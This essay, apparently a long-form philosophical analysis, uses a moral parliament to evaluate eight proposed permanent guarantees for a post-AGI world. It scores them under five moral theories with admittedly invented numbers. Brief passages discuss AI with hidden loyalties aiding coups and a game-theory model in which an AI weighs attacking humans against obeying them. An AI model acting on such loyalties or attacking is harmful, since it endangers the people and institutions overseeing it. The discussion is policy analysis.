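# Testing permanent guarantees for a post-AGI world in a moral parliament

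## Moral uncertainty and the idea of a moral parliament

A moral parliament is a way of making decisions without knowing which moral theory is correct. The person deciding imagines an assembly in which every theory they take seriously has delegates, in proportion to how likely they think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the assembly decides. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea at Oxford in the 2000s, and the usual examples are personal decisions, such as what to eat or how much to give away.

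Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, may leave some government or alliance able to write rules that last indefinitely. The parliament's task is to choose which guarantees should become permanent, assuming that some will and that nobody knows which moral theory is right. Each candidate is called a charter item, such as "No one may end humanity" or "No one may delete a digital mind of recognised moral status without its consent." The parliament votes each item in or out, and an item that fails goes back to ordinary politics, where people can go on arguing about it. A charter item that rested on bad ethics would be a worse mistake than an ordinary law that did, because voters could not repeal it.

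The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, by Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill, uses "moral uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to uncertainty about facts that matter morally. For example, whether a given computer program can feel pain is a question of fact, though a hard one. Whether it is good to create extra people, given that they will be happy, is a moral question that no further facts about those people would settle. A credence is how probable someone thinks a claim is, from 0 to 100 per cent. People can have credences in moral theories just as they can about whether it will rain.

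### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain the method using the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. The pie would do most for her welfare and the curry least. She has 40 per cent credence in Human Welfare, a utilitarian view on which only human welfare counts, and 30 per cent in Vertebrate Welfare, on which pigs count too but clams hardly do. She gives 10 per cent to Animal Welfare, on which clams count as well, and 20 per cent to No Pork, a rule-based view on which eating pork is always wrong. On each of the three utilitarian views, only the dish that produces the most welfare is permissible.

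| Dish | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Credence that the dish is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes | 30% |

If Kira follows the theory she finds most probable, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory, she orders the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure it is wrong to do so. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. According to Human Welfare, she stands to gain or lose only a slightly nicer meal. According to the other views, ordering the pie involves the mistreatment and slaughter of animals that matter morally, or the breach of an absolute prohibition.

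In a moral parliament, Kira's credences would be represented by 100 delegates, one for each percentage point, in blocs of 40, 30, 10 and 20. A delegate is an imagined representative who bargains and votes only for the aims of one theory. Newberry and Ord expect the 60 delegates outside the Human Welfare bloc to work against the pie, and the ten Animal Welfare delegates to work against the clams. No delegate strongly objects to the curry. Newberry and Ord therefore think curry is the most plausible result, though they grant that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict.

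That verdict is less certain than it looks. Curry is the worst of the three dishes according to Human Welfare, and the Vertebrate Welfare delegates also prefer linguine to it. The Animal Welfare delegates want both groups to give way, but with only one dinner to decide, the ten of them seem to have little to offer in return. If the 50 delegates who find linguine acceptable vote for it, it beats the pie by 50 votes to 40. Curry becomes much more likely if the delegates are settling a month of dinners at once, because the Animal Welfare bloc can then concede the evenings it cares less about. In this respect, a charter with several items suits the method better than a single dinner does.

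### From a blog post to a technical report

Theologians argued about moral uncertainty long before analytic philosophers did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, Jansenists in the seventeenth century held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Jesuits replied that one may act on a permissive principle if it is at least as probable as the principle that forbids the act. The subject then received little attention until the late twentieth century, and sustained attention only after Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000.

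Newberry and Ord date Bostrom's suggestion of a parliament to 2006. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom 2009), a short blog post of 1 January 2009, is the first public statement of the idea. It describes joint work with Ord and presents the parliament as "a kind of metaphor" that seems to get things roughly right. Bostrom imagines a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. This person's parliament would mostly choose selfish actions but would make concessions on the matters utilitarians consider most important. The person might therefore give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live for themselves. For a charter, the hope is that a theory with ten seats can get the one guarantee its delegates care about most by giving way on nearly everything else.

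The full account took another twelve years. In the meantime, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replaced the informal talk of negotiation with the mathematics of bargaining in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, a 2019 preprint published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024. In the preprint, they tentatively conclude that this approach does worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each option's score across moral theories, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. Newberry and Ord's 2021 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute is more favourable to the parliament and sets it out as a general framework.

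### What the rule leaves open

The basic rule is that an option is appropriate for someone if their moral parliament endorses it. Newberry and Ord treat this as a family of possible methods, because the rule does not specify how the delegates vote, what they vote on or what they may promise each other.

Under simple majority rule, a theory with 51 of 100 seats wins every vote, and the other 49 delegates have no influence. Newberry and Ord therefore lean towards proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

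The agenda can matter as much as the voting rule. Suppose three theories have equal credence and rank three draft charters from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the delegates vote between two charters and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. Votes between whole charters can cycle in this way, but a yes-or-no vote on a single guarantee cannot, since it has only two outcomes.

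The result can also depend on how much the parliament decides at once. Kira's parliament could settle one meal, all her dinners, or every choice of her life in one sitting. Newberry and Ord note that if the delegates take decisions one by one, they can end up with a sequence of results that is worse, according to every theory, than another they could have chosen. Deciding everything together avoids this, but is too complex for anyone to work out. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same trouble in their bargaining model, where the answer changes with how much of life the model includes, and any stopping point short of everything looks arbitrary. They call this the problem of small worlds. A charter of eight items is a fairly comfortable compromise. Eight yes-or-no choices make 256 possible charters, few enough for a computer to check each one, and give delegates enough to trade. The number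 of items is still arbitrary, though, and adding a ninth could change which of the first eight survive.

The last gap concerns deals between delegates. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong post inviting readers to help formalise the idea, quotes a comment in which Bostrom says that the imaginary delegates should not engage in blackmail. He adds that he and Ord have not fully specified what this rules out and have no rule for setting the agenda. A reply to the post describes a case in which even honest bargaining doesn't help, because there is only one decision to make. One theory holds that option A is vastly worse than option B, while a slightly more probable theory holds that A is slightly better. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so A wins. The commenter thought that a workable parliament would have to account for how strongly delegates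 feel, and saw only two alternatives, which were to exclude such cases or accept the bad result.

### One undecided person, or many people who disagree

The parliament described so far represents one person's moral uncertainty, and Newberry and Ord call it internal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept the analogy between an undecided person and a divided group, since both contain conflicting parts and can act only as a whole. But they insist that theories bargain only in a metaphorical sense, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree.

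A group would have to adopt any charter for the world after AGI, and it is easy to confuse a parliament that represents one person's moral uncertainty with one that represents a group's disagreement, because the numbers can look the same. Ten seats in a hundred for suffering-focused ethics, the view that preventing severe suffering comes before other goals, could mean that one drafter thinks the view 10 per cent likely to be true, or that one person in ten is wholly convinced of it. A good argument should change the drafter's allocation, while the population's depends on how many people hold the view. Real groups also have power, including armies, money, control over computer chips and the option of walking out. A state that owned most of the world's AI hardware would not settle for ten seats just because a philosopher gave its official morality a credence of 10 per cent.

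Several of the model's simplifying assumptions also fail in a real assembly. When the parliament models one person's moral uncertainty, the modeller can stipulate that delegates don't blackmail each other. In Bostrom's version, delegates also act as if a lottery weighted by votes will decide the outcome, though the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this device but concede that real legislators would eventually see through it. When real parties fail to agree, one may get its way by force, or the existing arrangements may continue. The parties know this, and it affects what each can demand.

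The individual parliament can represent future people and digital minds that do not yet exist, which seems an important advantage for a charter. They cannot send anyone to a real negotiation, but they have advocates in one person's parliament to the extent that the person gives credence to theories on which their interests count.

For these reasons, the parliament in the worked example represents a single hypothetical drafter who is unsure which moral view is right. If an item passes, that drafter has a reason to support it. Predicting whether the powers of the day would sign it would require a separate model of what they can do to one another.

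### The objection that moral uncertainty is irrelevant

Some philosophers think this whole approach is mistaken. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral credences usually have no bearing on what she ought to do. In one of her examples, Anne gives her husband what she has every reason to believe is medicine, but it is poison. Given her beliefs, Anne did what she should have done, so she is not to blame. If moral beliefs worked the same way, a person who was certain of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it. Harman rejects this conclusion using the example of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Max is blameworthy because he knows that he is killing innocent people, whatever he thinks about the ethics of it. On Harman's view, which she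 calls Actualism, what someone ought to do depends on her beliefs about the facts and on which moral theory is actually true.

Harman also gives an example that should worry anyone who assigns seats in a moral parliament. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive. He is 90 per cent sure that he should, but he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he gives that view a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, weighing the moral risks would lead Bob to refuse. Harman says he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he did not.

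Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that what matters is how likely a moral claim is, not how strongly the agent believes it. He puts the probability that women have a "proper role" of this kind at about zero, whatever Bob believes. He also argues that Actualism is no use to someone who is unsure, because a person who does not know which theory is true cannot follow the instruction to act on the true one. She can only try her best to do what she has reason to do, and that requires taking account of the chance that each theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports a further argument from Podgorski (2020) that when someone's moral and factual beliefs depend on each other, a rule that ignores the moral beliefs will sometimes recommend an act that is certain to be morally worse than an available alternative.

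The argument from the best try seems strong enough to go on with, because Harman's main argument is about whom to blame afterwards, while a drafter needs guidance beforehand. But Sepielli's answer to the driving case implies that seats should reflect probabilities a drafter could defend, so a prejudice should not get a delegate merely because somebody holds it. Sepielli admits that in calling the probability zero he is expressing his own credences. Two careful drafters could still disagree about how many seats Kantian ethics deserves, and no procedure exists to settle the disagreement.

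### What invented numbers can show

Nobody appears to have published the results of running a whole charter through a moral parliament, although Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built software for running such parliaments. The seats and scores in the worked example are therefore invented for illustration, not taken from a survey or a panel of philosophers. If the ban on ending humanity passes in the example, that is not evidence that the ban is right.

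Such a run can still show which conclusions depend on which assumptions. If an item passes whether utilitarianism has 10 seats or 50, two drafters who accept the scores can disagree strongly about utilitarianism and both vote for the item. If an item fails as soon as one theory drops below 40 seats, anyone who wants to make the item permanent has to argue that the theory is likely enough to be true to deserve 40 seats, which is hard to do for most moral theories. Other items may pass only because delegates trade votes, so their result depends on which deals the rules allow. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the result.

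## Eight candidate guarantees and how five moral theories score them

In the worked example, the delegates would accept or reject these eight charter guarantees, exactly as worded here.

| Item | Exact words |
|---|---|
| Survival | No one may end humanity or knowingly risk ending it. |
| Material minimum | Every living human is assured food, shelter and care. |
| Power limit | No person, faction or AI system may hold a permanent monopoly of coercive power. |
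| Liberty | Every person has bodily integrity, freedom of conscience and the right to leave a community. |
| Suffering ban | No one may create or keep a sentient being, biological or digital, in extreme involuntary suffering. |
| Digital standing | Digital minds that pass an agreed test of moral status may not be deleted, copied or altered without consent. |
| Expansion share | A fixed share of resources in space is reserved for creating as many flourishing lives as possible. |
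| Human rule | Final political authority stays with biological humans for good. |

Nobody seems to have proposed these eight guarantees as a set, though there are already proposed processes for drafting a global constitution for AGI, such as the one in *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution* by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues. Five of the guarantees condense recommendations that philosophers and lawyers have published for a world with advanced AI. The other three (survival, liberty and human rule) have no clear source as permanent guarantees.

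### Where the items come from

The power limit has the most developed source. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists preventing autocracy first among ways to keep humanity's options open. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill writes that AI could help someone seize power if AI systems are loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, if they have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or if a small group has sole access to AI that can plan a coup. His remedies include requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and buying military AI from several suppliers. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) would allow autonomous AI armies and police only under the joint control of several groups in society.

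The charter item turns these safeguards into a flat prohibition. Bostrom and Shulman expect that AI could enforce a treaty or a constitution permanently, but an AI system strong enough to enforce a charter against everybody forever would come close to holding the monopoly that the item forbids. A real draft would need either an exception for the enforcer or a way to divide its power.

The material minimum is a reduced version of what Bostrom and Shulman suggest. They think there is a plausible case that everybody should get at least "a fantastically good life", and a somewhat weaker case that each person should own at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the reachable universe. For eight billion people, that adds up to less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. Providing food, shelter and care would take far less. The item covers only living humans because, as Shulman and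 Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, digital minds could copy themselves very quickly. If every copy had an equal claim to a basic income, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to stay alive.

The same two authors supply most of the material on the suffering ban. They want to give great weight to reducing severe suffering, and they oppose creating suffering digital minds for entertainment. They also advise against making minds that will probably lead wretched lives, even if the minds would endorse having been made, since a developer could engineer the endorsement. The charter item bans only "involuntary" suffering, so a developer could still build a mind that consents to its own misery.

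The expansion share comes from a calculation in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option. To an ordinary human, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because 0.01 per cent of such wealth is still an astronomical amount. The charter item includes no figure, so total utilitarians' high score for it below assumes a large share.

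MacAskill treats the division of space as an open problem. He fears that whoever grabs the resources first will keep them, but he prefers to delay the decision and would support only laws that expire unless renewed. He would treat AI rights the same way. A permanent charter would therefore go against his advice on two of the items that draw on his essay.

### The right not to be deleted

Digital standing has the most surprising history, because the closest published proposal is one that its authors examined and turned down. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, ask which legal rights for AI would make a catastrophic conflict between humans and AI less likely. They set aside whether AI systems can feel anything. One candidate is a right not to be needlessly switched off, deleted or reprogrammed. (Both authors are visiting scholars at Forethought, so the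 literature behind the charter comes from a fairly small circle.)

Their model starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace than with war. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. Peace is worth 3,000 to each side, and war 1,000.

The right changes only the outcome in which humans exploit an obedient AI. They may still make it work mostly for them, but the law forces them to leave it something. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, the AI then gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. An AI that expects exploitation now does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. Since the humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000, the result is peaceful but hardly fair to the AI.

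It is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI needs more than 1,000 to keep obeying, and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement. No division of 3,999 can satisfy both, and the peace collapses. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that humans could credibly promise to respect such a right as AI grows more capable. They recommend letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can, because trade makes both sides richer and gives them a reason to keep the peace.

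If they are right, a charter cannot rely on digital standing to keep humans safe, and the case for the item has to be a moral one. Bostrom and Shulman make a version of that case, arguing that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. They also want developers to store enough information about the most advanced current systems to reconstruct them later, and suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this may be reasonable. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early decisions about their rights could shape the lives of the great majority of beings who will ever exist.

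### Three items without a clear source

The liberty guarantee comes from the human rights tradition. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights already protects freedom of conscience and the right to leave any country. The charter item goes further because it covers leaving a community, which can also be a sect, a company town or a settlement on another planet.

Most writers on AGI want humanity to survive, but they do not express that aim as a law. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes his Forethought essay, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes between making sure that humanity survives and making the future better if it does. He argues that both deserve work but does not propose a permanent prohibition. Read literally, "knowingly risk" in this guarantee would forbid any project whose backers admit to a one-in-a-billion chance of ending humanity, so courts would have to set a threshold.

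Permanent human authority has no obvious proposer, though there are arguments for it. MacAskill describes one extreme, in which humans keep all the power and own digital minds. At the other extreme, digital minds would vote like anyone else and soon make up nearly the whole electorate. Shulman and Bostrom consider several ways to defend a special privilege for humans, and ask whether arguing for one would be akin to a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think that preserving some human property and privilege could be a wise compromise. Permanent human authority goes well beyond that. It is on the list because many people would probably want it, and a charter vote that left it out would look rigged.

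### The five theories

Total utilitarianism has 30 of the parliament's 100 seats. Its delegates count welfare equally no matter which being has it or whether that being exists yet, so they value a new happy life as much as an equal gain for someone already alive.

Kantian rights theory has 25 seats. On this view, every rational being is an end in itself, and nobody may use one merely as a means, however much good would result. Its delegates consider which acts respect persons before considering which outcome is best.

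Human-centred common sense also has 25. It is more a summary of what many people believe than a theory: humans come first, people owe more to their own families and communities than to strangers, animals count for something, and machines count for little or nothing. Shulman and Bostrom mention a related philosophical view, on which a community or a species may favour its own members over outsiders of equal moral status. They note that states already do this when they are more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners.

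Suffering-focused ethics has ten seats. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), Magnus Vinding starts from the idea that saving a person from torment would be among the most important things anyone could do, then asks why it should matter who that person is or how far away they are. Delegates for this view value relieving such torment much more than creating extra happiness.

Egalitarians have the last ten seats. They care about how welfare and power are distributed, and above all about whoever is worst off. In the worked example, they extend this concern to digital minds and accept what Shulman and Bostrom call substrate non-discrimination, the principle that two beings with the same functioning and experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on.

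### The scores

Scores range from −10 to +10 and measure how much better or worse the world would be, by one theory's standards, if a guarantee became permanent. Zero is the score for having no such guarantee. The scores are invented, like the seat allocations, and the reasons behind them are open to challenge.

| Item | Total utilitarian (30 seats) | Kantian (25) | Human-centred (25) | Suffering-focused (10) | Egalitarian (10) |
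|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | +6 | +8 | +10 | −5 | +4 |
| Material minimum | +1 | +4 | +8 | +3 | +9 |
| Power limit | +2 | +7 | +5 | +1 | +6 |
| Liberty | −1 | +10 | +8 | −2 | +3 |
| Suffering ban | +3 | +1 | −2 | +10 | +7 |
| Digital standing | −1 | +6 | −7 | +4 | +5 |
| Expansion share | +10 | −1 | −2 | −10 | −3 |
| Human rule | −10 | −8 | +9 | −1 | −3 |

A delegate can value something and still give a low score to guaranteeing it permanently. Total utilitarians want people to eat, but they give the material minimum only +1, because a world with AGI would probably be rich enough to feed everyone without a permanent rule. Egalitarians give it +9 because they are less willing to trust that the rich would share.

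Eleven of the forty scores lie between −2 and +2. A modest change of opinion about the facts could reverse any of them.

### Why a suffering-focused delegate might vote against survival

The suffering-focused delegates give Survival −5 because they want above all to avoid vast suffering, and they worry that a surviving humanity could cause it. They still do not want anybody to die, and they would count the suffering in a violent end to humanity as a strong point in favour of the guarantee. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, argues that settling space would be more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values shaped the process. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with very large-scale suffering, argues that preventing extinction makes a vast future more likely but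 often does little to improve its quality.

The opposite score, say +2, is also defensible. *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* argues that the universe may not stay empty if humans die out. Another animal species might evolve a civilisation, or aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space, and any of these could do worse than humans would. A suffering-focused delegate who found this convincing would want humans to survive so that someone with a conscience had a say in what happened.

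The two scores reflect a disagreement about facts more than about ethics. Since the parliament allots seats only for moral uncertainty, each delegate has to account for factual uncertainty in the score. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that guaranteed survival is worth −10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth +2.5. The weighted average is −6 plus 1, which gives the −5 in the table. With these two values, the score is positive only if the chance of the bad case is below 20 per cent. Someone who shares Tomasik's pessimism can therefore be fairly confident that the score is negative, but others have no reason to accept it.

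Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue their hopes for space, rather than fight them, in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering. But the −5 reflects what the delegates want before anyone offers them such a deal.

### Digital minds, as utilitarians and Kantians see them

Total utilitarians care about a digital mind's welfare as much as anyone's, but they give digital standing −1 because digital minds are easy to replace. Shulman and Bostrom observe that a complete copy of the newest model can immediately replace a deleted digital mind, whereas a human baby takes nine months to be born and many years to grow up.

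A computer might run a mind that enjoys 10 units of welfare a year. After one year, a better design becomes available that would enjoy 12 units a year on the same hardware. Over ten years, keeping the old mind yields 100 units, while replacing it yields 10 plus nine times 12, or 118. A rule that requires the old mind's consent could reduce total welfare by 18 units, and the loss would recur on every machine where a mind preferred to go on living.

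The utilitarian −1 is among the least secure signs in the table. The calculation above assumes that deletion does no harm beyond the welfare the old mind misses. Shulman and Bostrom raise the possibility that death is bad in itself, in which case rapid turnover would be very bad. In the example, any harm greater than 18 units reverses the result. MacAskill also expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. If so, ordinary politics might treat most of the world's minds very badly, and even a clumsy guarantee would raise total welfare, which would support a score of +3 or +4.

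Kantians reach +6 for a different reason. Kant's moral law applies to all rational beings, whatever they are made of. If a digital mind can weigh reasons, make promises and refuse a request, then deleting it because a newer model is cheaper treats it as a mere thing. The item requires consent, which is close to the centre of Kantian ethics. Copying and altering matter as well as deletion, since rewriting a mind's goals without asking completely overrides its will.

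A Kantian could give the item 0 instead of a plus. On a stricter reading, a machine only carries out its programming and never acts on reasons of its own, so nothing digital would pass a test of moral status that this delegate had agreed to. The guarantee would then protect nobody and forbid nothing. The delegate would give it a minus only if they expected other people to adopt a loose test that gave rights to mere machinery and took rights from its owners.

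### Other scores that need defending

Human-centred delegates give a ban on extreme suffering −2 because it protects any sentient being, not only humans. Bostrom and Shulman cite factory farming as a case where humans violate animals' interests on a massive scale. A permanent ban would force a change in how most people get their meat, and would let the interests of animals and machines block human projects. The defensible alternative is +3, because meat without animals may well be cheap after AGI, and the ban also protects humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) claims that a wide variety of moral views give high priority to preventing intense suffering, even when it is not their top priority.

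Total utilitarians give the same ban only +3, because on their view a unit of suffering exactly cancels a unit of happiness, so great happiness elsewhere can outweigh torment. MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as goods. His estimate isn't a reason to raise the +3, because he reaches it by taking moral uncertainty into account. The parliament already does that by seating suffering-focused delegates, so using his figure here would count the same uncertainty twice.

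Liberty gets −1 from total utilitarians and −2 from suffering-focused delegates. Both fear that a permanent right would shelter people from interference even when interfering would do a great deal of good. For example, a community might refuse a treatment that would end a painful disease. But both scores could reasonably be positive instead. Utilitarians have long argued that free people usually find a better life for themselves than any authority would choose for them, which makes +3 easy to defend. Suffering-focused delegates could give +1, because bodily integrity also protects people from torture.

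The Kantian score of −1 for the expansion share reflects near-indifference. *Super-beneficiaries*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, describes deontological views (theories of duties and rights) as usually insensitive to scale, and suggests that they may be indifferent to how anyone uses distant galaxies. Since nobody owns those galaxies yet, reserving a share of them takes nothing from anyone. The score is slightly negative because Kantians dislike creating people in order to raise a total. Zero would be as reasonable, and would change the Kantian position from opposition to indifference.

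Total utilitarians give permanent human rule −10 because it is the surest way to prevent the outcome they favour. Shulman and Bostrom say that on a simple utilitarian view, assuming everybody complied, humans ought to hand over all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. A milder utilitarian could give −4, because human rulers might freely agree to something like the 99.99 per cent split. The score would still be negative, because a utilitarian would prefer not to depend on their goodwill. Kantians give it −8 because it would permanently exclude rational beings from government on the basis of what they are made of.

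### Scoring a theory of permissible acts

Newberry and Ord's delegates represent the interests of their theories. A utilitarian's interest is clear enough, since utilitarians want more welfare. But a Kantian has a list of things one may not do, and we can't derive a score for how good the world would be from that list.

MacAskill suspects that any plausible view of this kind needs some surrogate notion of the good, if only to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion who are slightly unhappy. That seems right, and it is enough to justify including a Kantian column. But a drafter can construct the surrogate in several ways, and different versions lead to different scores.

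The Kantian score for the suffering ban depends heavily on whether it measures the rights violations the ban prevents or the ones its adopters commit. A single computer might contain a great many mistreated minds, so the ban would do very well on the first measure, perhaps +7. But Kantians usually think each person must refrain from violating rights, even when a violation would stop others from committing more. Enforcement would be intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society would have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including by monitoring private computers. If that violates people's rights, whoever adopts the charter is committing the violation, and a Kantian might give the ban −4.

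Technology might weaken the objection. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether a crime is happening and then erases all other memory of the visit. The +1 in the table is an awkward compromise between these readings. It also reflects an old dispute among Kantians about whether beings that can suffer but cannot reason have rights of their own.

A second problem is that no score in the table can be lower than −10, while many Kantians hold that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Kantian delegates give human rule −8 and liberty +10, so a charter containing both is worth +2 to them, and they should prefer it to a charter with neither. Some Kantians would find that outrageous, because they think nobody may secure their own freedom by agreeing to the permanent subjection of others. To represent them faithfully, a drafter would have to score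 human rule at minus infinity, and no offer from the other delegates could then make up for it.

The drafter could also let Kantians mark each guarantee only as required, optional or forbidden. That would be truer to the theory and enough for a yes-or-no vote on a single item. But it would erase the difference between liberty at +10 and the suffering ban at +1, so the Kantian delegates could not tell which requirement to give up first in a negotiation. Because the method relies on negotiation, the worked example uses ordinary scores, even though they fit the theory less well. The signs in the Kantian column are therefore more reliable than the sizes. To a lesser degree, the same is true of human-centred common sense, which also includes duties to family and community that do not reduce to good outcomes.

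### When one guarantee changes the value of another

The simplest way to score a whole charter under a theory is to add up the theory's scores for each guarantee in it. This assumes that a guarantee has the same value whatever else the charter contains, which is plainly false for several pairs of guarantees.

Suffering-focused delegates give the suffering ban +10 and the expansion share −10, but adding these scores is a poor way to value a charter with both items. These delegates fear expansion mainly because of the misery that might come with it, and an enforced ban would prevent much of that misery. Suppose that expansion is worth −3 to them once the ban is in force. A charter with both items is then worth +7, whereas adding the original scores gives 0, the same as a charter with neither. The ban also becomes more valuable if expansion is going to happen anyway, because it moves the total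 from −10 to +7. That is a gain of 17, more than the scale's maximum score of 10. MacAskill touches on the same link when he lists open questions about space, including whether the owner of distant resources may use them to create beings that suffer terribly.

Total utilitarians score the expansion share +10 and human rule −10, but the two are connected in a similar way. They dislike permanent human government largely because humans might leave the galaxies empty or keep them for themselves. If the charter has already reserved a large share for flourishing lives, human rule does less damage, and its score might be closer to −4. The two guarantees together would then be worth +6 to a utilitarian instead of 0.

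Some guarantees are also linked by their wording. Liberty belongs to "every person", so if digital standing passes, a court may decide that recognised digital minds are persons. The human-centred delegates who gave liberty +8 would then have guaranteed freedom of conscience to software. Limiting liberty to "human" or "biological" persons would reassure them but alienate the Kantians.

Nearly every other guarantee depends on survival, since without humans nobody can be fed, be free or hold final authority. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest, in another essay in Forethought's series, that the value of the future may be the product of how well humanity does on several separate challenges. If there are two challenges and humanity is halfway to solving each, the future has 0.5 times 0.5, or a quarter, of its possible value. Solving one raises this to a half, a gain of 0.25, and then solving the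 other raises it to the full value, a gain of 0.5. Solving a challenge is therefore worth twice as much once the other is solved, and worth nothing if the other has failed completely. If this model is roughly right, guarantees support one another much more than a table of separate scores can show.

A drafter could avoid the problem by scoring whole charters, but the five theories would then need 1,275 scores instead of 40, because eight items can form 255 charters with at least one item. Scoring only the pairs would be more manageable. Eight items form 28 pairs, so the five theories would need 140 extra scores for how much the two guarantees in each pair add to or subtract from each other. Someone would have to invent all of these scores, and few people have firm opinions about how much a ban on suffering changes the value of human government to an egalitarian.

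The worked example therefore adds the forty scores without adjusting for how the guarantees affect one another. This matters little for guarantees such as the material minimum and the power limit, which have little effect on each other. It matters most for the expansion share, because its value to two of the five blocs depends heavily on whether the charter also includes the suffering ban or human rule.

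## Voting on each guarantee separately under different credences

The simplest way to run the parliament is to vote on the eight guarantees one at a time and forbid deals between delegates. Each delegate votes for a guarantee if their theory gives it a positive score and against it if the score is negative. A guarantee passes if it gets more than 50 of the 100 votes.

Liberty passes by 60 votes to 40. The Kantians (25 seats), the human-centred delegates (25) and the egalitarians (10) all give it a positive score, while the total utilitarians (30) and the suffering-focused delegates (10) vote against it. It would still pass as long as the two opposing groups had fewer than 50 seats combined. The same reasoning gives an exact condition for every guarantee.

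| Item | Votes for, at baseline | Who votes against | When the item passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 | Suffering-focused | Suffering-focused credence is under 50 |
| Material minimum | 100 | Nobody | Always |
| Power limit | 100 | Nobody | Always |
| Liberty | 60 | Utilitarian, suffering-focused | Their combined credence is under 50 |
| Suffering ban | 75 | Human-centred | Human-centred credence is under 50 |
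| Digital standing | 45 | Utilitarian, human-centred | Their combined credence is under 50 |
| Expansion share | 30 | Everyone except utilitarians | Utilitarian credence is over 50 |
| Human rule | 25 | Everyone except the human-centred | Human-centred credence is over 50 |

The first five items go into the charter, and the other three go back to ordinary politics. Digital standing misses by six votes.

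### Only the sign of a score counts

Digital standing is kept out of the charter by one of the weakest opinions in the parliament, the utilitarians' score of −1. Utilitarians have respectable reasons for scoring it at either −1 or +1, and at +1 it would get 75 votes and pass easily. The human-centred delegates score it at −7, but their 25 votes would still go against it if they scored it at −1.

The suffering ban has 75 votes, but the Kantians are pivotal, meaning that their votes decide whether it passes. They supply 25 of the 75 and score the ban at only +1. A Kantian who objects to inspectors searching private computers might well score it at −4. If the Kantians did so, the ban would get exactly 50 votes and fail.

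The material minimum and the power limit would survive this kind of change. The material minimum would still have 70 votes if the utilitarians, who score it at only +1, turned against it. The power limit would have 60 even if both the utilitarians and the suffering-focused delegates stopped supporting it.

### Six other ways to fill the seats

The baseline is only one drafter's view. The next table gives the votes in favour if each theory has 20 seats, and if one theory has 60 seats and the others have 10 each. An item needs more than 50 votes to pass.

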